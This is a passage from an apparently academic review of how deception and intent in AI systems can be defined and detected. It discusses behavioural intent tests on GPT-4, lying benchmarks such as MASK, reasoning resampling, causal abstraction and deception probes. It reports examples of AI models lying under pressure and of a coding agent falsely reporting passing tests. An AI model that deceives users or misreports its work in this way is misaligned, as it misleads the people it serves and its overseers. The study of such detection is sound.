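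This proof covers the inequality but not the minimality clause, whose two readings matter here. Under the behavioural definition, a smaller set of outcomes is enough if guaranteeing it makes the agent switch to *any* other policy. Daniel, the philanthropist, would switch to the other programme if the schools were guaranteed, so he behaviourally intends to support the schools but not the clinics. On the one-alternative reading of the inequality, he intends to support both. He satisfies both of the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem is false on that reading. It holds on the all-alternatives reading if the reference set contains every available policy. This argument, which is ours, means that we can't tell by watching Daniel which reading is right, because both are compatible with everything he would do.

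If the agent is not robustly optimal, the behavioural test can be wrong in either direction. A rigid agent may behave the same way even when its aim has already been achieved, so the test misses the intention. An erratic agent may change its behaviour for an irrelevant reason, so the test finds an intention that isn't there. The test is also unreliable when two actions earn the same. In the refund case, the support agent lied although an apology would have earned as much, which violates the second assumption. Ward and colleagues note that a very broad range of systems can count as having intent under their definition, and they think the definition is more appropriate the better we can model a system as maximising utility.

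### Moving a coin and prompting GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When di Langosco and colleagues put the coin in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level. Guaranteeing that it would get the coin did not change its policy, so the coin was not a sufficient reason for that policy. Another agent had trained on levels with coins in many places. It no longer ran to the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so by the test it had intended to get the coin.

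On the original levels, both agents run right and reach the coin. A model in which an agent is trying to reach the coin and one in which it is trying to reach the end of the level predict the same behaviour there. Moving the coin distinguishes the two models, but only because the evaluator has separate variables for the coin and the end of the level. Someone whose model had a single variable for "finishes the level" would not have thought to move the coin.

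Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4 by editing its prompts, in what they call demonstrations. In one, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 advised them to chew an aspirin if they weren't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

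In another experiment, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed and stopped hinting. If the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting, so it had not intended to make the user say "apple". They also told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 then tried to get the user to say "monkey", and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. By the test, it had intended to make the user say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

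### Does editing a prompt change only one variable?

The C-4 translation shows how hard it is to set only one variable by editing a prompt. It seems odd to infer from GPT-4's refusal that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives, partly because of how its behaviour changed, which the test doesn't measure. An agent with that aim would have had no reason to translate once the user already knew how, but it would have had no reason to refuse on principle either.

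The user's claim to know how to make C-4 was meant to establish what the user knew, but it also named the explosive. Two more prompts, which Ward and colleagues did not try, could separate the effects of the two.

| What the user adds | Names C-4? | Claims to know? | GPT-4's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no | translated |
| "I already know how to make C-4" | yes | yes | declined |
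| "I already know what this text explains" | no | yes | not tried |
| "This is about C-4, which I can't make" | yes | no | not tried |

If GPT-4 declined whenever the prompt named C-4, whatever the user claimed to know, the user's knowledge would not explain the refusal, and this would remove the odd attribution. We still would not know whether GPT-4 had recognised the instructions from the start, because under both of Ward and colleagues' explanations, the name causes the refusal.

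The heart attack prompt has a similar weakness. "An ambulance is already on the way" is meant to guarantee medical help, but it also suggests that somebody has taken the symptoms seriously, which might itself make aspirin seem a better idea. And if GPT-4 does not treat the user's claim as true, help is not guaranteed from its point of view. The "banana" test is better designed because it has a control, the "apple" prompt, which makes the same kind of edit with a different fruit.

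Ward and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. It can be hard to tell whether a response has changed in a meaningful way, and they count any difference in meaning as a change of policy. Responses can depend on small details of the prompt. It is unclear how far the terms "agent" and "policy" apply to language models, or how close these models are to robustly optimal. The evaluator must be able to make enough interventions, and cannot feasibly check every minimal set of outcomes. The evaluator's causal model must also match the system's own, which is a problem here because evaluators who disagree about the system's model would want to use the test to settle that disagreement.

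### An automatic check and its reference policy

In a small enough game, an evaluator can make every intervention. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that takes a policy, a reference policy and a proposition, and goes through every setting of the game. If it finds a setting where all the clauses of the definition of deception hold, it labels the policy deceptive.

The experimenters used this program as a *shield* during training. The speaker starts with a policy they know to be safe. When the speaker finds a better policy, the program compares the two. If the new policy isn't deceptive, the speaker adopts it, and it becomes the reference for the next comparison. The experimenters compared the shield with *path-specific objectives*, a method that trains the speaker as though its choice could not affect the target's choice.

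They tried both methods on the war game and on a game in which the target bets on a number from 0 to 2 that only the speaker can see. The speaker usually gains when the bet is right. In one round in ten, the speaker would gain more if the target bet on the next number up (or on 0, if the number is 2). The speaker can either report the true number in every round or misreport it in those rounds.

| Training method | War game | Number game |
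|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | deceptive, optimal score | deceptive, optimal score |
| Path-specific objectives | not deceptive, best honest score | not deceptive, poor score |
| Shield | not deceptive, best honest score | not deceptive, best honest score |

Path-specific objectives do badly in the number game because the speaker can score only by influencing the bet. The shield blocks only influence that the program labels deceptive.

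Sahbane and colleagues describe the program as sound and complete because it tests every setting, but its verdict still depends on the reference policy. In the war game, they discuss the honest policy as the alternative. Suppose training started from "always retreat" instead. This policy never leads the target to think that a weak speaker is strong, so it could pass as safe. It earns only 0.1 on average, because the target attacks every time. Even if the target were guaranteed not to attack, always retreating would earn 2.1, less than the 2.9 from always defending. If we hold only the target's decision fixed, Ward and colleagues' inequality therefore implies that a speaker that always defends does not intend "no attack", and the program would accept the policy it was meant to block.

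A program that compared payoffs within each setting, instead of averaging over them, would avoid this mistake. A weak speaker that retreats and escapes attack earns 3, more than the 2 it gets by defending. With averaging, the result could also depend on the order in which the speaker tries policies. If the speaker found the honest policy first, that policy would become the reference and the program would block always defending, but the program would allow always defending if the speaker tried that first.

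Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. Each game lasts one step, the target's policy is fixed, and one can find the best policies by hand. They note that testing every setting might be impractical in larger games, and that the shield needs a safe policy to start from.

### What past behaviour leaves open

Ward and colleagues defend applying their test to GPT-4 partly by citing Richens and Everitt's result that one can infer the correct causal model of an environment from how a robust agent behaves under interventions. An evaluator has usually seen the agent's behaviour under only a few of those interventions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt examine what an evaluator can infer from those few in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025).

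They assume that the agent chooses the best option according to an internal causal model, and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where we observe it. In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and a patient's blood pressure also affects recovery. They describe two internal models that agree exactly on how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment. Then some patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The equations give these recovery rates.

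| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| As observed, in both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, in one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, in the other model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with either model prescribes B now, but if its patients were on the second drug, an agent with one model would keep prescribing B and an agent with the other would switch to A. No amount of data from the original environment could show which model the agent has. We could still find out by giving the agent patients on the second drug and seeing what it does, so this isn't residual disagreement. But a long record of behaviour in one environment may not help us answer a question about another.

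Bellot and colleagues prove when an evaluator can rule out a decision in a new environment. Ruling one out tends to be easier if the new conditions were already common in the old environment, and it also helps to have observed the agent in several environments. If the agent knows only that something about a variable will change, but not how, the evaluator can't rule out any decision from past behaviour. In the medical example with the second drug, the agent's behaviour limits the advantage it could see in B over A to between −0.4 and 0.8. If its beliefs may be off by a distance of up to 0.1, the range grows to between −0.55 and 0.88. The range can be wider still if the agent cares about something that merely correlates with recovery, and it is as wide as possible if we know nothing about that correlation.

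They also prove that we can't infer all of an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even in an environment where we know the effect of every decision. Suppose an agent "intends" to be fair if, in its own model, belonging to a different group would have made no difference to how a person fared. Any behaviour is compatible with this intention, so we can never conclude from behaviour that an agent intends to be unfair. Fairness in this sense depends on what would have happened to the same person in a different group, and we only see what actually happened.

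Causing a false belief on a particular occasion raises the same problem. Suppose that 60% of users form a false belief after a misleading message and 40% form it after a plain one. If everyone who would form the belief after the plain message would also form it after the misleading one, the misleading message made the difference for only a third of the users who formed the belief after reading it. If none of them would, it made the difference for all of those users. Both possibilities fit any experiment that shows each user only one message, so two evaluators could disagree permanently about one user even if they agree on which variables to use. There may well be a fact about what that user would have believed after the other message, but behavioural tests can't reveal it.

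### Asking for the belief separately

Ward and colleagues infer an agent's beliefs from how it acts. One could instead ask the system what it believes when it has no reason to lie, then compare this with what it says under pressure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) do this in *The MASK Benchmark* with about 1,500 examples. Each has a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a particular falsehood, such as protecting an employer's reputation, and neutral prompts about the same fact. They ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. Another language model identifies the answer each response commits to, and a program compares these answers. The model's statement counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently.

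Among ten well-known models from early 2025, since superseded, the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statements had been true, and its answers matched the verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

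Measuring the speaker's belief separately removes some of the disagreement about it. But the neutral prompt is still an edit, and the pressure prompt might change what the model believes as well as what it says. Ren and colleagues try to prevent this by excluding prompts that offer "new evidence". The belief is also not always measured. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of the benchmark's six types of example has no neutral questions, because the prompt itself supplies the facts.

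MASK does not test for intention. Ren and colleagues define lying as requiring an intent to make someone believe the statement, but they say this intent is "built into the fabric of the examples". A model might write a false press release because it has learned to complete whatever draft it gets. MASK would count this as lying even if the model would have written the same release had the public been guaranteed to believe the falsehood anyway. MASK therefore can't settle a disagreement about what the model was trying to achieve.

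The score also depends on how we count evasive answers. The benchmark's honesty score is the proportion of examples in which the model does not lie, which would be 73.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two measures differ by at least 27 percentage points on the same responses.

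### Resampling a model's reasoning

Editing the model's own reasoning, instead of the prompt, offers more control. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, take the written reasoning that precedes an answer, keep the first $k$ sentences and have the model finish it 50 times. The proportion of these continuations that end in deception estimates how likely deception is at that point. They measure the effect of sentence $k$ by the change it makes,

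$$\Delta_k = p(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{first } k \text{ sentences}) - p(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{first } k-1 \text{ sentences}),$$

and say that the model commits to deception where $\Delta_k$ exceeds 0.3. A language model generates each word from the text so far, so this procedure holds fixed everything the continuation depends on except chance. The evaluator also doesn't have to invent a sentence and hope that the model interprets it as intended.

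They applied this to four reasoning models in five settings, where the model bluffs at cards, guides someone through a maze, recommends investments, sells a used car or negotiates a job offer. No prompt includes an instruction to deceive, but each setting rewards deception. The proportion of deceptive episodes with a point of commitment ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for R1-Distill Qwen-7B, and the first such point came on average between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning. In the other episodes, they found no single sentence that made so large a difference.

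People who read the reasoning found these points meaningful. A majority of readers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the extract stopped just before the sentence, and in 78.7% when the extract included it. But the number of points depends on the threshold. About two thirds of the changes above 0.1 are smaller than 0.2, so a lower threshold would find many more. Merrill and Srivastava chose 0.3 because it is about three times the worst-case sampling error, so their threshold is based on noise rather than on what commitment is.

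They also say that their labels track deceptive actions and "not intent or pragmatics". In the maze, they label any move off the shortest route deceptive, so an honest mistake counts. R1-Distill Qwen-7B in the maze had the highest rate of commitment to deception of any model and setting, 81.8%, but some of these may be commitments to a wrong answer about the route. Resampling can show when the model settled on a move, but one has to change the incentive to learn why. The guide earns money for each instruction, so one could pay it a flat fee instead and see whether the bad moves continue. If they did, they would probably be mistakes.

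### Scoring the same transcript twice

There seems to be no published study that applies two definitions of deception to the same transcripts and reports how often the verdicts differ, though a few come close. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gives each model one score for deceptive intention and another for deceptive behaviour. For most models, the intention score rises as the questions get harder. However, these scores describe a model's overall tendencies and are not competing verdicts on a single response.

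*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests seven models on software development tasks, reports separate rates for active and passive deception. With English prompts, the rates are 58.81% for active and 63.81% for passive deception. With Chinese prompts, they are 57.14% and 64.29%. Active and passive deception are different kinds of behaviour, so the gap between their rates doesn't measure disagreement between definitions. Even if the two English rates came from applying two definitions to the same responses, the definitions could disagree about anywhere from 5% to 77% of those responses.

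Other evaluators avoid the comparison by choosing one definition in advance. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, rejects a definition based on intent because intent "is not identified from the transcript". It also rejects counting only plainly false statements, because that would miss omissions and invented sources. Instead, it looks for misrepresentations that matter to the user. This makes scoring possible, but it doesn't show where a definition based on intent would have given a different verdict. To find those cases, a study would have to run the extra experiments needed to test for intent and publish both verdicts for each transcript.

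## Evidence from inside AI systems

Two causal models that predict the same behaviour in every situation may still describe different computations. An evaluator who can inspect a system's internals might be able to check which computation the system performs. For the coding agent that falsely reports passing tests, this would mean finding out whether it internally represents the user's belief or only the user's approval.

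### Testing a simple model against a network

A neural network is itself a causal model. Its variables are *activations*, the numbers that its neurons compute layer by layer. We know its equations exactly, and we can intervene by overwriting some activations and letting the rest of the computation run. But it has far too many variables for anyone to identify a belief or an intention by inspecting them. *Causal abstraction* relates the network to a simpler model by requiring interventions on the simpler model to have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network.

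Suppose the coding agent knows whether a user has read the test log, whether a colleague has warned them about the failed tests, and whether the work costs too much. It lies only when a lie would win approval. In the *belief model*, the agent first works out whether the user would believe the lie ($B = 1$ if they have neither read the log nor been warned), then lies if $B = 1$ and the cost is acceptable. In the *approval model*, it works out directly from the three facts whether the user would approve. The two models predict the same report for every user.

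To test the belief model, we choose a map that assigns some part of the network's activations to $B$. We run the network on one user and record that part. Then we run it on another user, overwrite the same part with the recorded values and let the network finish. This procedure is called an *interchange intervention*. In the example below, no colleague has warned either user.

| Run | Read the log? | Too expensive? | $B$ | Report in the belief model |
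|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | no | 0 | accurate |
| Bill | no | yes | 1 | accurate |
| Ann, with $B$ copied from Bill | yes | no | 1 | false |

The agent gives both users an accurate report, because Ann would see through a lie and Bill would not approve the work even if he believed one. If the part we copied from Bill's run into Ann's carries the user's belief, the combined run represents someone who would believe the lie and can afford the work, so the agent lies. If that part carries only the predicted approval, which is "no" for both users, the report stays accurate.

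In symbols, let $x$ be Ann's input and $x'$ be Bill's, let $f_N$ and $f_M$ give the outputs of the network and the simple model, and let $h_B$ be the activations assigned to $B$. The test succeeds if

$$f_N\big(x,\; h_B \leftarrow h_B(x')\big) \;=\; f_M\big(x,\; B \leftarrow B(x')\big).$$

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of input pairs for which this holds. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so the map may also apply an invertible function to a layer's activations, overwrite part of the result and then apply the inverse.

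### Several algorithms in one small network

This would settle the matter if exactly one simple model passed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The two algorithms have different intermediate variables.

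The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They found 85, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 maps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four functions didn't reduce it significantly further.

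These counts overstate the problem for verdicts about deception. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm, but a verdict about deception doesn't depend on where in the coding agent a belief variable is. The finding that different algorithms passed is still relevant, because the coding agent might likewise fit both the belief model and a rival with no variable for belief. The rival first combines the log with the cost, then checks for a colleague's warning, and it predicts the same reports.

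Méloux and colleagues consider several replies, one of which is that explanations only have to help us predict and control a system, so having several does no harm. This is reasonable for many purposes, but the belief model and its rival predict the same reports and can still imply different conclusions about intention. Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this criterion did not narrow the candidates to one. They are more hopeful about stricter criteria, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states, with a justification for anything left out.

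*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a related problem in three small pretrained language models rather than toy networks. Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Overwriting 12 neurons with values recorded during the first step alone usually changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among questions where the full set changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This was rarer when the model was confident, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results. The experiment shows that there is often no unique set of neurons to credit with the answer, but it doesn't show that different algorithms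 fit.

In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other questions made almost no difference. The neurons' values hardly vary between questions, so zero is far outside their usual range. The dispute about normality therefore arises here too, even though we know all of the network's equations. Whether the neurons count as causes of the answer depends on whether we allow contingencies that the network never normally produces.

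### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. If we allow any invertible map, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, provided that:

- one could list all the possible inputs, as with written text;
- every layer of the network preserves all the information in the input;
- for every possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it;
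- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, because no layer loses information, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the inputs from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do and produce activations that make the network do it. The map then performs the computation that we attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. If the coding agent satisfies these assumptions, some map fits the belief model to it perfectly, and another map fits the rival model just as well.

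They also found such maps in practice, using language models of several sizes. The task was to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. With a powerful enough map, a simple algorithm for this task perfectly fitted even a network that had random weights and could not do the task.

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which in these experiments could do little more than rotate the activations. This seems to help, since the fit then became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model and improved roughly in step with the model's own performance. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and other research suggests that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they too may supply part of the solution.

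We could instead require a map to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with unfamiliar names, the fit was poor. I find this requirement more convincing than linearity because it targets the overfitting directly. Neither requirement guarantees a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables directly to sets of neurons, so a linearity requirement has no transformation to restrict. Testing on new inputs doesn't help much either, because XOR has only four basic inputs and so leaves little to generalise to.

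Evaluators can also assume more about the system. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm identifies a causal abstraction under a low-rank assumption, which suits systems where many neurons do similar jobs. Two evaluators who made this assumption about the coding agent might agree on one causal model, but they would need a reason to make it. *Position* (2026), which audits interpretability papers, argues that every method in the field relies on assumptions of this general kind and that researchers should state them.

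### Intentions without a matching variable

So far we have assumed that if an agent has a belief or an intention, some part of its network represents it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this need not be true in general. Some states do have a simple counterpart, such as the single direction in some chat models' activations that reliably triggers a refusal.

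Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and an opponent can use this pattern to predict its play. Yet the program needs no component for discovered attacks, because the search can produce each one separately. They call such a pattern *tacit*. In less extreme cases, an intention might consist of several simpler states, or a network might have separate mechanisms that do the same job for differently worded requests.

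An agent's lies could therefore depend on what users believe, as Ward and colleagues' behavioural test requires, even if the agent has no variable for belief. Failing to find such a variable would show that the agent lacks the intention only if having an intention requires one. Smith and colleagues don't think it does. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. On their view, an explicit representation may be enough for belief, but it isn't necessary. Other philosophers hold that it is necessary. Evaluators could therefore disagree about whether a coding agent that has only a collection of separate rules has the intention.

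### Finding examples of deception

One could try to avoid these problems by training a detector on examples of deception and honesty, without first working out how a network represents either. This requires reliably labeled examples, which Smith and colleagues argue we don't have.

Part of the difficulty is telling strategy from habit. A dog whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, we would have to see what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. We can ask the same question about a language model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice.

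Role-play is another source of doubt. One prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as a secret service agent who has to reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so, but it also narrated its posture and tone of voice, as a novelist would. MASK counts the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model treated the situation as real.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, ordinary questioning rarely got it to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues think Gemini may have been sincere. If so, an evaluator would be wrong to label its answers as lies because they contradict what it says elsewhere.

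Some models write out a plan to deceive in their reasoning, which usually makes labelling easy. But if we rely on written plans alone, we label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write out its plan, and a detector trained on those labels may learn only to recognise explicit talk of deceiving. Smith and colleagues don't think these difficulties are insurmountable. They are more optimistic about studying agents that take actions, since an action can contradict the agent's statements.

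### What a deception probe detects

The most common detector is a *linear probe*, which classifies a response using a weighted sum of the network's activations. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) told six language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and trained probes on each model to distinguish the two kinds of argument. Accuracy was near chance for the smallest models, 70–80% for the larger ones and over 90% for the best reasoning model.

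The labels came from the instructions, not from the belief or decision form of the definition. Nobody had to believe the arguments, and whoever gave the instructions knew which answers were wrong. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture true deception. They also found no single "deception" direction. After they removed the direction a probe had used, a newly trained probe often still worked. They could repeat this about 20 times in one model and nearly 100 times in two others.

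More recent results are mixed. Most are reported as AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but performance fell sharply when the writing style changed, unless the training data included varied styles. A single direction reached only 0.61 to 0.80. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents scored 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The probe read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while it processed transcripts of another, Gemini. Its signal must have come from the transcripts, so it is at best indirect evidence of what Gemini was trying to do.

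*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how one probe can have two interpretations. A model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training with rewards, one model lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the game calls for, because the two are always the same with allies. When Jayabahu tested this probe on conversations with rivals, its AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, which means it ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards.

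A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true bit perfectly. The first probe's low score therefore fits a probe that had been tracking the prescribed answer, and doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The two interpretations made the same predictions about allies, but data on rivals separated them, so this was ignorance rather than residual disagreement. Jayabahu adds that the prompt states the bit, so the second probe may only be reading a copy that the model retained. Its success doesn't show that the model believes the bit or uses it in deciding what to say.

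Better probes would not settle what counts as deception. If two evaluators labelled the same transcripts using different causal models, they would train different probes, and each probe could be highly accurate when measured against the labels of the evaluator who trained it.

### Which verdicts could internal evidence change?

Internal evidence is most useful when evaluators disagree about what the system's own model contains. Suppose they use an interchange intervention to find a variable inside the coding agent for what the user believes, with a simple map that also works for new users and new kinds of evidence about the tests. Anyone who claimed that the agent tracks only approval would have good reason to change their mind. Failing to find such a variable would be weaker evidence for that claim, because the agent's belief about what the user believes might be tacit.

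In the jacket case, we might discover that the shopping assistant represents only whether the buyer makes a purchase. This would be a reason to give the buyer's decision two values when we judge what the assistant intended. But the verdict differed because of the buyer's belief, and nothing inside the assistant determines how finely we should describe the buyer's choice. Inspecting the buyer's brain might not help much either. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believes it is in the bedroom, on a flat surface or in a coat pocket.

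Internal evidence could show which replies the support agent considered when it lied about a refund. If it compared the lie with an apology, that is some reason to include the apology in the reference set. If it never considered apologising, evaluators could still disagree about whether to include the apology. Internal evidence might also show that the system that inflates its monthly figures represents the developer's rule against doing so. This would make it harder to call the inflation an honest mistake, but we still wouldn't know whether to rank situations by the rule or by how often the system breaks it.

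## Rules for drawing one verdict from several models

If two apt models still give opposite verdicts after an evaluator has used all the available facts, the evaluator could report both verdicts. To report a single verdict, the evaluator needs a rule for combining the two.

Theories of causation need such a rule too. McDonald distinguishes a *local* verdict, which holds in one model, from a *global* verdict, which takes every apt model into account. We can apply four rules to deception:

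- Under the *some* rule, the system deceived if the verdict is "yes" in at least one apt model.
- Under the *all* rule, it deceived only if the verdict is "yes" in every apt model.
- Under the *relative* rule, every verdict has to name the model, or the background possibilities, for which it holds.
- Under the *weighted* rule, the apt models share a total weight of 1, and the system deceived to a degree equal to the combined weight of the models with a "yes".

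The table applies these rules to the worked cases, with equal weights for the apt models of each case.

| Case | Some | All | Relative | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking jacket | yes | no | deceived into choosing the premium jacket, but not into buying a jacket | 0.5 |
| Misleading chart | yes | no | yes if the reviewer might have held a figure back, no if exactly one figure had to arrive | 0.5 |
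| Refund nobody issued | yes | no | yes compared with refusing to answer, no compared with apologising | 0.5 |
| Inflated monthly figure | yes | no | yes by the developer's rule, no by frequency | 0.5 |
| False test report (belief form) | yes | no | yes in the evaluator's model, no in the agent's | 0.5 |
| Used-car sale (belief form) | yes | yes | yes in every apt model | 1 |
| Garage fire (did Bob intend the damage to the car?) | yes | yes | yes in every apt model | 1 |

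In the car sale and the garage fire, stability excludes the models that yield a "no", so the rules agree. Their verdict on the garage fire seems wrong, but no rule for combining models can correct a mistake that all the apt ones share.

### One model is enough

The *some* rule is the usual choice in theories of causation. McDonald lists Hitchcock, Woodward, Weslake, and Blanchard and Schaffer among the philosophers who use it. Under this rule, one thing caused another if the effect depended on the cause in at least one apt model. Each model compares what happened with particular alternatives, but the rule lets us say that one thing caused another without adding "relative to those alternatives".

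This rule is justified because an apt model is accurate, so the dependence it represents is real even if a coarser model leaves it out. The rule also suits verdicts on intention, because conservative extensions preserve a "yes" but can overturn a "no".

The *some* rule risks a false "yes", because one odd model is enough to produce it. McDonald gives an example with the Prince of Wales, who ate biscuits instead of watering the Queen's plant. Suppose the biscuits gave him a stomachache. If we hold fixed the greenhouse lock and the layout of the palace, he could either water the plant or eat the biscuits, but not both, so he would have had no stomachache if he had watered the plant. An accurate model can therefore contain just two variables, whether he watered the plant and whether his stomach ached, and in that model his failure to water the plant caused the ache. Under the *some* rule, that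 failure is simply a cause of his stomachache.

A defender can reply that the model isn't apt because it leaves out the serious possibility that he both waters the plant and eats the biscuits. The reply is fair if we can say which possibilities are serious. For deception, the defender also needs a way to exclude models like the one of Bob's fire, in which an extra variable makes a side effect count as intended.

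### Every model has to agree

The best-known exception is Hall (2007), in *Structural equations and causation*, who requires every apt model to agree, according to McDonald. Hall's main complaint against the standard theories is a separate one, that they ignore the distinction between an object's default state and departures from it. But the *all* rule is attractive because if a verdict of deception holds in every apt model, nobody can overturn it by producing another apt model.

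McDonald also counts Halpern, Hitchcock and Pearl as users of this rule in some of their work, although they don't describe themselves that way. They try to justify using a particular model and then take the verdict from it. She treats this as the *all* rule with criteria so strict that only one model, or one class of equivalent models, passes. The local verdict is then also the global one, so this approach is the most vulnerable if adding a variable changes the verdict.

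The *all* rule can easily produce a false "no" in cases of deception. Suppose a target has three options and the speaker earns the same from two of them. An evaluator can group those two into one option, as the two-option model does with the premium and basic jackets, but the model then can't show that the truth would have moved the target from one to the other. If such groupings are apt, then under the *all* rule a speaker who doesn't care which of two options a target takes will almost never count as deceiving them about which is better.

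A defender of the *all* rule would say that the grouping leaves out something essential, since the buyer cares a lot about which jacket they get. This may well be right, but it supports stricter criteria of aptness rather than the *all* rule.

### Why the choice between "some" and "all" can seem unimportant

McDonald concludes that with the *some* rule, the criteria of aptness have to exclude every model that gives a mistaken "yes", and with the *all* rule, every model that gives a mistaken "no". In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* she calls the choice between the rules "merely conventional", because it only determines which models a theory of aptness has to exclude. If the criteria excluded every model with a mistaken verdict of either kind, the two rules would always give the same verdict.

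The *some* rule for deception is also the *all* rule for its absence, because "some apt model has the verdict 'deceived'" means the same as "not all apt models have the verdict 'did not deceive'". If an evaluator applied the *some* rule to both statements about the jacket, that the assistant deceived the buyer and that it did not, both would count as true. Anyone who adopts one of these rules must therefore also decide which statement it applies to.

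The choice of rule is a matter of convention only if the evaluator can adjust the criteria for aptness afterwards. McDonald notes that nobody has given a complete account of aptness. An evaluator who has to use today's criteria will still have apt models that disagree, as in the first five rows of the table, and in those cases the choice of rule determines the verdict.

Another option is to define causation so that apt models never disagree about it, as *Causation, Production, and Dependence* tries to do. The paper starts from a relation of *production*, which fits the clearest causal judgements but can hold in one model and not in another. It then weakens this relation until it no longer varies between models. Whatever produces an effect still causes it, but some things count as causes without producing their effects. This makes "yes" verdicts more common, as the *some* rule does. It would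 help with the misleading chart, where the models disagree about causation, but not in cases where they disagree only about intention.

### Saying what a verdict is relative to

McDonald thinks the *some* rule leaves out part of what makes a causal claim true. The Prince's failure to water the plant caused his stomachache given the lock and the layout of the palace, but not given that he could have done both. Both of these claims are true, and there is no further question about whether the failure was a cause without qualification.

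She separates two properties that people often conflate. Causation is *real*, in her sense, if what causes what doesn't depend on minds or language. It is *objective* if questions about it have determinate answers without any qualification. Her relativism gives up objectivity but still treats causation as real. We choose which background possibilities to consider, but we don't choose what caused what, given those possibilities. Similarly, an evaluator can choose whether to compare the support agent's lie with a refusal or an apology, but can't choose what each would have earned.

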